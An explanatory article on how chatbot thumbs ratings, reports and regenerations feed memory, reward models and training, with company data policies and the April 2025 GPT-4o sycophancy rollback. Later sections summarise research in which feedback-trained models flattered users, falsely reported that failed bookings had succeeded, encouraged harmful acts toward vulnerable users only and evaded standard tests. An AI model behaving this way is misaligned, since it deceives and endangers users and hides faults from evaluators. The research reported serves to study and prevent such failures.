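# Why in-product thumbs and reports often fail to change a chatbot's behavior for that user

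## What can and cannot change when a user rates, reports or regenerates a message

Most chatbots put buttons under every answer. A *rating* is a one-click judgment on one message, such as a thumbs up, a thumbs down, a heart or a number of stars. A *report* flags a message or a character to the company as harmful, illegal or against its rules. A *regeneration* asks the same model for another answer to the same message. Using these buttons usually doesn't change how the chatbot treats that user afterwards, although many people expect it to.

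Suppose a user asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth, receives nine paragraphs and clicks thumbs down. The next day she asks about a wine stain and receives nine paragraphs again. The product is working as designed. Apart from random variation, a chatbot's answer depends on the shared model, the company's standing instructions and the context, and her click changed none of them.

### What an answer depends on

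The *shared model* is the single set of trained numbers, called parameters or weights, used to answer everyone who uses the product. Companies normally don't change these weights while the model is in service. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) gives three reasons: changing the weights requires training infrastructure, it can damage skills the model already had ("catastrophic forgetting"), and every new version needs a fresh round of evaluation and safety testing. *Memento-Skills* (2026) also cites cost and complexity. Researchers are working on exceptions. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) discusses a November 2026 paper about a model that adjusts its own weights, which its developers tested by having it repair a "broken" version. That research is still some way from a chatbot that changes its weights in response to each user's feedback.

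The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation. The company can rewrite it quickly for all users at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such change, made late on a Sunday night to reduce the faults of a new ChatGPT model. Restoring the previous model took about another 24 hours.

The *context* is the text the model reads before it answers. It holds the system prompt, all the earlier messages on both sides of the conversation, and anything else the product inserts, such as files or notes about the user. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the developer documentation for Claude, compares the context to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the training data. When somebody sends a fifth message, the software sends the model the first four again, together with the replies, so a chatbot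 that seems to remember an earlier remark is reading it again. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, written for ordinary users, also explains that every turn re-sends the whole window.

A typed remark therefore enters the context, while a click normally adds no words to it.

### Four routes to a different answer

A click, or the complaint behind it, can reach later answers in four ways.

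| Route | Who gets the effect | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the current conversation | This user, in this conversation | Seconds |
| Stored memory or settings | This user's account | At once, or within about a day |
| Training of the shared model | All users | Weeks or months, if at all |
| Human review queue | Whoever the decision concerns | Days or longer, if the company acts |

Conversation text, memory and settings produce *personal adaptation*, which changes answers for one account only. Training produces *global adaptation*, a change to the shared model or its standing instructions that affects all users. A review can lead to either, or to a decision that doesn't change later answers.

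If the user with the tablecloth had typed "too long, two sentences please", those words would have stayed in the context, and the next answer would very likely have been short. But the effect can wear off because the context has a maximum size. Current flagship Claude models take up to a million tokens (word fragments), which Anthropic equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, which covers a ChatGPT model from earlier in 2026, lists a limit of 16,000 tokens for free users of the fast version. When the space runs out, some chat products drop the oldest messages, and others replace the conversation with a summary that may lose details. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the context grows, even before it is full. A new conversation starts without the correction unless the product has stored it.

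That storage is *memory*: notes about a user, or excerpts from past chats, that a product keeps and inserts into later contexts. Memory doesn't change the model's weights; it adds a line such as "prefers short answers" to the start of the next conversation. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves such notes during a chat and has them in the next one; an older version of the feature updated its summary every 24 hours. Settings can act faster. OpenAI says that a change to ChatGPT's setting for concise answers applies immediately to all chats, including ongoing ones. That setting is the direct remedy for this user. Her thumbs down is a poor substitute, since OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps as possible sources of personalization, but not ratings.

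A company could use thumbs ratings to personalize a product for the user who gave them, and OpenAI once did. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* describes a daily briefing in which a thumbs up or down on a card helped select that user's later topics. Users could also view and delete their feedback history. OpenAI later decided to retire the briefing.

An experiment by Tablan and colleagues gives some idea of how much one click could achieve on this route. They gave Mistral Large, a model whose weights anyone can download, 97 simulated customer-service tasks for a bank, four times each, without changing its weights. Without memory, the success rate stayed flat across the four attempts. In another condition, the system learned after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, and wrote itself a rule for next time. Its overall success rate was 1.6 times the rate without memory. When it also received the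 correct solution after each failure, its success rate was 2.6 times the rate without memory.

A chatbot can therefore learn something from a single yes or no once the software turns it into text included in a later context, and it can learn more from a correction. But the experiment makes a thumbs down look somewhat more useful than it is. The experiment's yes-or-no feedback was always right, because a program checked whether the bank's database ended up in the correct state. A thumbs down on a nine-paragraph response could mean that the response was too long, wrong or rude, or that the user pressed the button by accident. The three researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system.

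Reports mainly go to the review queue. Reviewers at the company judge whether the flagged message or character breaks its rules, and they may then remove content, restrict an account or do nothing. None of this changes the model's weights or the context of the reported conversation. If the company later trains on the reviewers' decisions, they can affect the chatbot only through an update to the shared model, which is much slower. OpenAI's page on Pulse lists reporting separately from the thumbs and gives no timeframe for reviews.

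### How ratings train the shared model

Training on ratings begins by turning each click into a number. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses 1 for positive feedback and 0 for negative, and defines this signal as a function of the context and the response, without the user's identity as an input.

These ones and zeros then train a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts how much people will like an answer. Engineers give it an answer that somebody has rated, compare its prediction with the rating, and adjust its weights to shrink the difference. After many examples, it can score answers that nobody has rated. Engineers need these scores because training the chatbot takes far more judgments than users supply.

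The next step is *reinforcement learning*. The chatbot's model writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats over a great many prompts. The score can include more than user ratings. OpenAI also considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules for model behavior, and the result depends on how much each signal counts. The company saves versions of the model during training, called *checkpoints*, and tests a candidate before putting it into service.

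The complaint about the tablecloth enters this process as a single zero among many ratings. If most people who rate household advice reward thoroughness, the reward model will give long answers high scores, and reinforcement learning will make them more common for everyone. The woman who objected would then be worse off, even though her rating was counted.

Any effect of a rating would also come late. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in the year after its launch in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. The pace is now quicker. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for autumn 2026 list GPT-6 Astra on September 3, GPT-6 in the main chat on October 7, and three other releases of GPT-6 or GPT-6.1 models for the Work and Codex parts of the product between September 22 and October 26. But a model released next month may not have been trained on last week's ratings.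 According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation around a rating, but it gives no date for this and does not commit to doing so.

### Regeneration is another draw

Regenerating a message only gives a second response to the same input, according to a member of OpenAI's user forum. The member was replying to a newcomer who thought, in the thread *Question about training the chat, and what info it retains*, that "regenerate" and "bad response" both train the chat. Regeneration is easy to mistake for teaching because it produces a different answer within seconds.

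A regenerated response differs from the first because the software picks words at random. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. A different pick early on can lead to quite a different answer. Regeneration repeats this process with the same weights and context, so the probabilities are the same.

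Say that an answer to the tablecloth question has a 60% chance of being too long. The original answer and three regenerations make four draws, and the probability that all four are too long is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13.

The user therefore has an 87% chance of seeing at least one short answer in four tries, and on average she needs two and a half. It will look to her as though the chatbot adjusted to her preference on the second or third attempt. But every attempt had the same 60% risk of a long answer, and so will the answer to a similar question in a new conversation the next day. Within the same conversation the odds may improve a little, because the short answer she kept is now part of the context and later answers tend to resemble earlier ones. That improvement would come from the text of the answer, and she could have had the same effect by typing a four-word request for short answers.

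The calculation assumes that 60% is the risk for this question. If it is an average over many questions, some of them will get overly long answers nearly every time, and regenerating will rarely help with those. At a risk of 95%, four answers in a row will all be too long 81% of the time.

Some menus offer plain regeneration alongside more useful options that add an instruction. *Response Refinement*, a catalogue entry on ChatGPT's interface, lists "More concise" and "Add details" beside "Try again". Choosing "More concise" makes short answers more likely, while "Try again" draws from the same probabilities as before.

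A company can also regenerate answers itself, before the user sees any. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a system for the chatbot app Chai that generated several answers to each message, scored them with a reward model and showed only the best-scoring one. This did not change the chatbot's weights. Chai's data set held 50 million partial conversations and included users' regeneration requests and star ratings. With four answers to choose from and a scorer that always ranked shorter ones higher, the user with the tablecloth would get an overlong answer 13% of the time instead of 60%. But the scorer learns from all users' behavior, so it would rank short answers higher only if other users had also responded better to them.

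## Where a rating goes in ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants

A thumbs down usually gives the company more than a yes or no. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a help page for people with personal Claude accounts, when a user clicks either thumb, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, along with any custom style or preferences that applied to it. It doesn't store raw files from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied their text into the chat. If the woman with the tablecloth had spent an hour on her divorce before asking about candle wax in the same chat, the stored record would contain both.

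For users who have not agreed to training, a rating can also extend Anthropic's storage of a conversation from 30 days to five years. Anthropic introduced the five-year period in a privacy policy that took effect on September 28, 2025. A version dated September 10, 2026 has "may store" where the help page has "will store", according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

Google collects more. When a user sends feedback on a Gemini answer, Google collects the associated conversation and any content in it, which can include personal material that Gemini fetched from connected apps, according to *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. The August 2026 privacy FAQ accompanying Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* covers people who have switched off Keep Activity, the setting that saves their chats. Google normally holds their chats for 72 hours. If they send feedback,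 it also collects the last 24 hours of their chats for context and keeps whatever its reviewers have looked at for up to three years.

Those reviewers judge whether answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. A thumbs down could therefore lead a reviewer to write the two-sentence answer the user wanted, but it would reach her only through a later Gemini model that everybody else gets too. Google describes this work for reviewed chats in general and doesn't say how often a rating leads to a rewritten answer.

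Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Excel and similar programs, has the least intrusive of these designs. Microsoft receives only the thumb until the user presses Submit in the feedback pane. Submitting also sends the prompt and the answer. Microsoft receives the chat history and any files only if the user agrees, usually after a preview.

### What de-linking does to a rating

Anthropic unlinks feedback from the user's ID, such as an email address, before using it, and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. It may use the feedback to judge how well the service works, do research, study user behavior and train models.

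A rating that is no longer linked to an account can't change the answers that account gets by this route. Anthropic doesn't say this, but it follows from the policy and from how personalization seems to work. To give one person shorter answers, the software has to use her account to find her record when she opens a new chat, and it can't do that after de-linking. If she rates six overlong answers in six different chats, Anthropic will have six records and no user ID to connect them.

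A rating could still, in principle, change Claude's behavior for the user who gave it. Anthropic removes the user ID before it uses the feedback, so the rating must stay linked to the user for some time after the click, and engineers could build a feature that uses the link during that time. The help page describes no such feature. Separately, Claude's memory can draw on a chat whether or not anyone has rated it. Removing the ID also doesn't make the feedback fully anonymous, because people type their own names into chats.

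Keeping feedback linked to the user would not be enough to personalize the chatbot. Microsoft keeps names on feedback from Microsoft 365 Copilot, so an employer's IT administrator can see who sent what, and users can look up their own submissions in a portal. But the stated purpose is to improve the product for the user and everyone else. For the consumer version of Copilot, Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* is the plainest company statement that feedback is pooled. Its example of training on consumer data is that the models can learn from "an aggregated set of thumbs up/thumbs down selections".

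Google and Meta leave themselves more room to use a rating to personalize later answers for the person who gave it. When Keep Activity is on, Google saves feedback in the user's account activity and uses that record to personalize Gemini, depending on settings and region. In principle, then, a thumbs down could affect that user's later answers. But when Google explains Gemini's memory, it mentions past chats and the "personalized insights" drawn from them, not ratings. Outside reviewers get copies of the feedback that Google has disconnected from the account.

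Meta's *Privacy Policy*, in force since December 16, 2025, allows the company to use interactions with its AI to personalize that AI, people's Facebook and Instagram feeds, and the ads they see. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, reviewed the change for Open Terms Archive, a project that records such revisions, and counted feedback given to the AI among the interactions Meta collects. The policy would therefore let Meta use a dislike on an AI answer to change the next answer or ad, but Meta doesn't say that it does either. Companies don't build everything that such a broad permission allows, so the policy is weak evidence that ratings personalize anything.

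### Ratings from people who have opted out of training

ChatGPT users can opt out of having OpenAI train on their conversations, but rating an answer can undo that choice for that conversation. OpenAI says that if people who have opted out send feedback, the entire conversation "may be used to train our models". A user who has opted out and rates an answer in the hope of better ones therefore certainly loses some privacy, while the rating may or may not contribute to a shared model.

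The thumbs buttons don't make clear when a chat can be used for training. In the OpenAI forum thread *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, o.auth had moved from a team plan without the buttons to a personal Pro account with them, and worried that their presence meant OpenAI was training on the chats. Another member confirmed that the buttons stay visible after opting out of training, and correctly added that they share nothing unless the user chooses to send feedback. But the member had inferred this from OpenAI's rules for software developers, having found no clear explanation of ChatGPT's own buttons.

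Anthropic and Google have similar exceptions. Anthropic's permission to train on feedback doesn't depend on its training setting. Google does not train on new chats while Keep Activity is off, unless the user sends feedback.

Microsoft tells consumer Copilot users who opt out of training that it will exclude their future conversations, and its answers on the subject contain no exception for ratings. Microsoft also doesn't say there whether a thumbs rating without the conversation counts as part of the "conversation activity" that the setting controls. Human reviewers still see some Copilot conversations, and users cannot opt out of that review.

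### Work accounts, and the five assistants compared

An employee's rating can affect data use more than a private user's, because business contracts usually rule out training by default. In the business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company commits not to train on customers' chats by default, except on chats that someone has rated. One employee's rating can therefore allow training on a conversation that the employer's contract would otherwise have protected. Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can prevent this by switching off the "Rate chats" setting. Anthropic de-links the feedback from both the user's and the customer's IDs.

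OpenAI doesn't train on business data unless the organization opts in. Developers who use the API, the service that connects OpenAI's models to other software, can opt in by giving feedback in the Playground, a testing tool. Google lets people with school accounts, and some with work accounts, click a thumb but not add comments or files. For Gemini Notebook, a separate product, Google promises customers of its Workspace office software in *What happens when you send feedback* that no human reviewer will see their material, even after they rate an answer.

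Meta's nearest equivalent is the "/feedback" command, which customers can type to rate their experience when chatting with a business that uses Meta's AI to reply. The customer, the business and Meta can all see the conversation, and Meta may use both the messages and the feedback to improve its AI.

| Assistant | Stored with a rating, and for how long | Link to the account | Training after an opt-out | Business use |
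|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Entire conversation; no period given for ratings | OpenAI reduces personal information in training data | Allowed for the rated conversation | No training unless the organization opts in |
| Claude | Entire conversation; up to 5 years | Removed before use | Allowed for the rated conversation | A rating permits training; owners can turn ratings off |
| Gemini | Conversation, or the last 24 hours of chats if Keep Activity is off; up to 3 years once reviewed | Removed from reviewed feedback | Allowed for the feedback and the chats sent with it | Some work users and all school users can only click |
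| Copilot | Consumer version: no rule specific to ratings; conversations kept 18 months | Identifying details removed before training | No exception for ratings stated | Administrators can read feedback with names, delete it or turn it off |
| Meta AI | No rule specific to ratings; Meta decides case by case | No rule specific to ratings | No rule specific to ratings | The business can see the conversation |

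The third column matters most to a user who wants to know whether a click will change her own answers, and two of the five companies give no clear answer there. OpenAI reduces personal information, which could mean deleting phone numbers from the text or unlinking the text from the account.

### Regenerations and side-by-side choices

Companies explain the thumbs in some detail but say very little about other feedback signals. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documented two that have been part of ChatGPT for years. In May 2023, when a user regenerated an answer, ChatGPT asked whether the new one was better, worse or the same. By May 2024, it sometimes showed two answers side by side and asked the user to choose.

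Side-by-side comparisons are valuable for training because a thumbs down doesn't show why the user was dissatisfied. If a user sees a long and a short answer to the same question and picks the short one, the choice must come from a difference between the answers. Companies pay raters to compare pairs of answers this way for a reward model, and a side-by-side choice gets the same kind of judgment from a customer for free.

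OpenAI's rule on feedback very probably covers such choices, since it mentions the thumbs only as an example. But it doesn't name them, so someone who has opted out can't be sure whether picking the left-hand answer lets OpenAI train on the conversation. It is even less clear whether regenerating an answer without rating it counts as feedback, since the user may be dissatisfied or just curious. Google's notice says it collects logs of how people interact with Gemini, and Meta's policy covers "metadata" about interactions with its AI. Both phrases could include a regeneration, but neither company says what it does with one. The Chai developers' use of regeneration requests shows only that training on them is possible.

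### What the companies leave out

None of the five companies discloses in its help pages or policies what share of ratings it uses in training, how it selects them, or how much time usually passes between a rating and a model trained on it. Storage periods don't reveal that delay either. Anthropic, for example, keeps a rated conversation for up to five years and could train on it at any point in that time, or never.

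Meta comes closest to describing a schedule. It says it adds people's interactions with its AI to its training data on a rolling basis, and that labels on the data might include human ratings. But it trains mostly on unlabeled data, and those ratings could come from paid workers.

ChatGPT feedback has reached a model in at least one confirmed case. Cooper and Zafiroglu cite OpenAI's account of training reward models for GPT-4 partly on ChatGPT users' feedback about false answers. Those reward models helped make GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts. But OpenAI mixed the feedback with comparison data that it had labeled separately, so it is hard to say how much the users' feedback contributed.

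Without these figures, nobody outside the company can trace a rating's effect. If the next version of Claude gives shorter answers about stains, the woman who complained might think her thumbs down caused the change. But Anthropic might equally have changed its training for other reasons and never used her rating.

### What the buttons let people say

Cooper and Zafiroglu, both at the Australian National University, asked what kind of participation these buttons allow. In May 2023 they surveyed 526 ChatGPT users recruited through social media, online forums and Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. They then analyzed ChatGPT's interface with a framework that sorts a design's effects into what it requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses and allows.

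Of the respondents, 76% had used the thumbs, 63% had given feedback after regenerating an answer, and 29% had written a comment. These figures don't show how common rating is among all users, because the researchers sought people who had given feedback and screened the Prolific participants with a question about it. The respondents were also early users, mostly under 35, who described their behavior from memory. Daily users were more likely than others to click the thumbs, but the association was weak (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1). If this holds more widely, pooled ratings lean slightly toward the tastes of heavy users.

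The researchers conclude that ChatGPT's design encouraged quick, individual judgments about performance and discouraged group feedback and discussion among users. People had to chat before they could rate, which excluded those who were affected by the technology but didn't use it. They couldn't revise a rating after submitting it. Of the 152 people who had written comments, only 11% had received any follow-up from OpenAI. When asked whether OpenAI had dealt with the reason for their comment, 47% neither agreed nor disagreed.

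People who wrote comments rarely did so to raise social or ethical concerns. Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this to the design of the feedback system, but their evidence doesn't establish that. The comment box accepted any text, and OpenAI had publicly asked for reports of risks and harms, even offering prizes of $500 in credits in December 2022. Perhaps most people who open a feedback box just want the product to work better. The researchers would have needed to compare different interfaces to separate the two explanations, and they studied only one.

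The interfaces of 2026 mostly match the researchers' description. Gemini's users can still pick a reason such as "Offensive / Unsafe" and add a comment, although the researchers feared that such options would shrink to a bare button. Gemini and Copilot also accept feedback that isn't attached to any answer, but Gemini requires people to sign in first. Meta describes only Like and Dislike buttons for answers on the Meta AI website. None of the companies describes a way for a group of users to submit or discuss a rating together.

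Some assistants allow feedback to be deleted after it is sent, but with limits. Microsoft 365 Copilot's users can view the feedback they sent, and their administrators can delete it. Gemini's users can delete their saved activity, but copies that reviewers have already seen remain for up to three years because Google has disconnected them from the user's account. Anthropic also removes the user's ID from feedback, which probably makes it hard for users to correct a rating later.

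Cooper and Zafiroglu would like companies to discuss with the public what these systems are for, which would give people a say on matters that a thumb can't express. The buttons also don't address the smaller problem of the woman with the tablecloth. None of the help pages describes a rating that applies only to the account that gave it. Someone who wants short answers for herself and someone who thinks everyone should get them both click the same thumbs down, and the company can't tell them apart unless they add a comment.

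## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: ratings that changed the model for everyone

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Complaints about its flattery began immediately. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that when one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI found that the new version also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on April 28.

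In this case, users' ratings did change the model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the update changed the default model for all of them, whether or not they had ever rated a response.

### How OpenAI makes and tests an update

OpenAI starts from a base model trained on a large body of text. Engineers train it to imitate good answers by people or by other models. Then they use reinforcement learning, with scores called reward signals that come from several sources. An update often contains many small changes to this process. Engineers test the changes separately, then combine them into one candidate model and test that too.

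OpenAI runs offline evaluations of the candidate on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talk to it at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations test mainly for harm that a malicious user could do, and a bad result can stop the release. Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which it gives different versions to different users and compares their thumbs ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and how much they use the product.

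Thumbs-up ratings can therefore count in both training and the A/B test. This makes the test a poor safeguard against training too heavily on those ratings, because a model trained to get them will also do well on a test that counts them.

For the April update, engineers made many candidate versions and A/B tested a handful. The winner was known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

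OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have settled the disagreement. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. OpenAI had written rules telling the model to avoid it, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI released HH because the users who tried it had responded well, and a week later described the decision as "the wrong call".

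### How thumbs can outweigh a better signal

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI doesn't describe the primary signal or say how much weight each signal had, but an example with invented numbers shows how the weakening could happen.

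Suppose the training software scores two answers about the cereal café. The primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. The thumbs signal, which reflects what users tend to like, gives the frank answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If *w* is the share of the total score that comes from thumbs, the totals are

frank answer: 0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.4 × *w*

flattering answer: 0.5 × (1 − *w*) + 0.9 × *w*

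The frank answer leads by 0.30 without the thumbs signal, and by 0.68 to 0.62 when *w* is 0.3. Once *w* passes 0.375, the flattering answer scores higher and training makes flattery more common, even though the primary signal hasn't changed.

The example also shows how changes that pass tests separately can fail when combined. If another change, perhaps to memory, cut the frank answer's lead by 0.10, that answer would still be ahead by 0.20. Combining that change with a thumbs signal at 0.3 would put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04, assuming the effects add up.

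OpenAI's early assessment was similar. The update changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but each may have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation. They report that the teams that examined HH found they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

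In both explanations, the ratings are at least partly responsible. But OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI had used thumbs in training before this update. It described them as a normal part of how it teaches its models, and it had already used some ChatGPT feedback to train GPT-4's reward models.

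### Days for a wave of complaints, months for a rating

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It spent the next two days watching how people used the new version, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

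OpenAI could act this quickly because neither remedy required training. The system prompt is only text, and the previous version already existed. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company also withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, in June 2025, less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve answer length, but monitoring software had detected an increase in flagged content.

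A rating takes much longer to have an effect if it has to change the weights. Major updates to GPT-4o came about ten weeks apart on average, and the wait can be longer because engineers have to finalize the training data before they can train and test a candidate model. If updates come every *T* weeks and engineers finalize the data *L* weeks before each release, a rating waits between *L* and *L* + *T* weeks, and *L* + *T*/2 weeks on average.

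OpenAI doesn't publish *L*. If it were six weeks, a rating given just before the data cutoff would take six weeks to affect the model people use, and one given a day later would take about sixteen. The average wait would be eleven weeks. These figures assume that OpenAI uses the rating.

The gaps between updates also vary. In *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, Willison (2025) dated the previous update to March 27, only four weeks before the April one. In 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's fast "Instant" model on February 10, March 3 and March 16. Frequent releases shorten the wait, but a rating can affect the model only after training and testing.

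Ratings can also help without being used for training. OpenAI watched user feedback, among other signals, that April weekend, so a sudden rise in thumbs down could have alerted it to a problem. But that would have required many people to object to the same thing at once. One woman's complaint about nine paragraphs on candle wax would not have been enough. OpenAI's fix also applied to everyone, so people who had enjoyed the flattering version lost it too.

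The rollback was also an incomplete fix, because the restored version, a late-March one known internally as GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have undone improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

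A more thorough repair came with GPT-5 on August 7, more than three months after the rollback. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that researchers scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same scoring method for training and testing. If it did, the improvement may look somewhat larger than it was, just as a model trained on thumbs looks good in an A/B test that counts thumbs.

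### Why developers discount ratings

OpenAI points out that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, so developers have good reason to collect ratings. But a rating reflects what a user thought at that moment, with the information they had, so training on it can reward answers that only seem good.

Half a year before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far training on user feedback could change a model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on simulated thumbs ratings. Other language models played the users and judged the answers. Each round of training made answers with a thumbs up more likely and those with a thumbs down less likely, and the next round started from the updated model.

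In one task, the chatbot had to book a flight or something similar, but the booking tool returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage violence, theft or drug use when the user wanted to hear that. It also learned to agree with extreme political views and to nudge undecided users toward harmful choices. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, even though the starting model had been through safety training.

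The researchers then changed the therapy task so that only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from context and gave harmful encouragement only to them and appropriate advice to everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training.

Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm in the therapy task, even when they made up up to 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, but in the booking task this replaced the lies with subtler attempts to discourage the booking.

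These results also show that training on pooled ratings can teach a shared model to answer different kinds of people differently, because its answers depend on the context. In principle, the woman's thumbs down could lead a later model to give shorter answers to people who write as she does, including her. But the model would need some clue in the context that it was answering such a person, and a plain question about candle wax contains none.

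The experiment doesn't show how common such behavior would be in a real product. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble, and concede that the simulated feedback was not representative of real users. In the 2% experiment, the vulnerable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible, although the result held without those hints. Harmful behavior also increased after training in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, so the effect wasn't limited to one small model.

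*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied "disempowerment potential" in real users' conversations with Claude, meaning that Claude might lead people to believe something false, make moral judgments for them, or take over personal decisions and actions. An AI model rated this potential in 1.5 million conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025, on a four-step scale from none to severe. In a check against human labels, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one step.

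Severe cases were rare. Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work, reports rates of about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a larger share of thumbs up than the average rated interaction. The pattern held across subject areas, so people giving more thumbs up when they talk about relationships or health can't fully explain it.

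Ratings were well below average, however, when the conversation contained signs that the user had acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgment that wasn't really theirs. Some of these users regretted sending a partner or relative a message Claude had written. But when users had apparently come to believe something false, their ratings stayed above average, probably because they hadn't noticed the error.

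A thumbs up given before the user sent the message would have recorded only their satisfaction with the draft. But the study compared different conversations, so it can't show that individual users changed their minds. It also doesn't show how the same people would have rated a franker answer, and people who click the thumbs may differ from other Claude users.

The same researchers tested whether a reward model would favor such answers. They made 360 prompts designed to lead Claude to take over a user's judgment, collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a reward model trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Picking answers this way did not greatly change the share of disempowering answers. A reward model with broader goals can therefore avoid the strong bias one would expect from the raw thumbs ratings, but this one didn't correct the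 problem.

Developers therefore have good reason to combine ratings with other signals and limit how much the ratings count. They also have to guard against people who rate dishonestly to push a model toward harmful behavior, a risk that Williams and colleagues mention. These precautions protect users as a group, but they further reduce the effect of any one person's rating.

### What OpenAI has said about ratings since

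After the rollback, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily when collecting and using feedback, and to block a release over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when the A/B results look good. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reported that the company had "changed how we use feedback", without explaining how, and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

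OpenAI also says there that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That measure would not have stopped the April update, since HH won its A/B test partly because more people came back daily. The company still had a strong commercial interest in daily use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

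User signals continue to shape the product. When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI said it continuously trained the router, which chooses the model that answers each message, on signals including how often users preferred particular responses. In March 2026, OpenAI said GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. OpenAI didn't specify in that announcement whether the feedback came from thumbs, written comments or surveys, and it hasn't said whether it still uses the thumbs reward signal from April 2025.

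An update to GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, 2026, was meant to reduce overly long answers, as the woman with the tablecloth had wanted. It applied to everyone who used that model.

In its first explanation of the April failure, OpenAI also said that users would be able to choose from several default personalities and, closer to what she expected from her click, give real-time feedback "to directly influence their interactions." Users can now choose a personality and adjust the chatbot's warmth and use of emoji in settings, but OpenAI's list of what personalizes ChatGPT still doesn't include ratings.

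## Meta AI's heart reactions: how many users' ratings become one score

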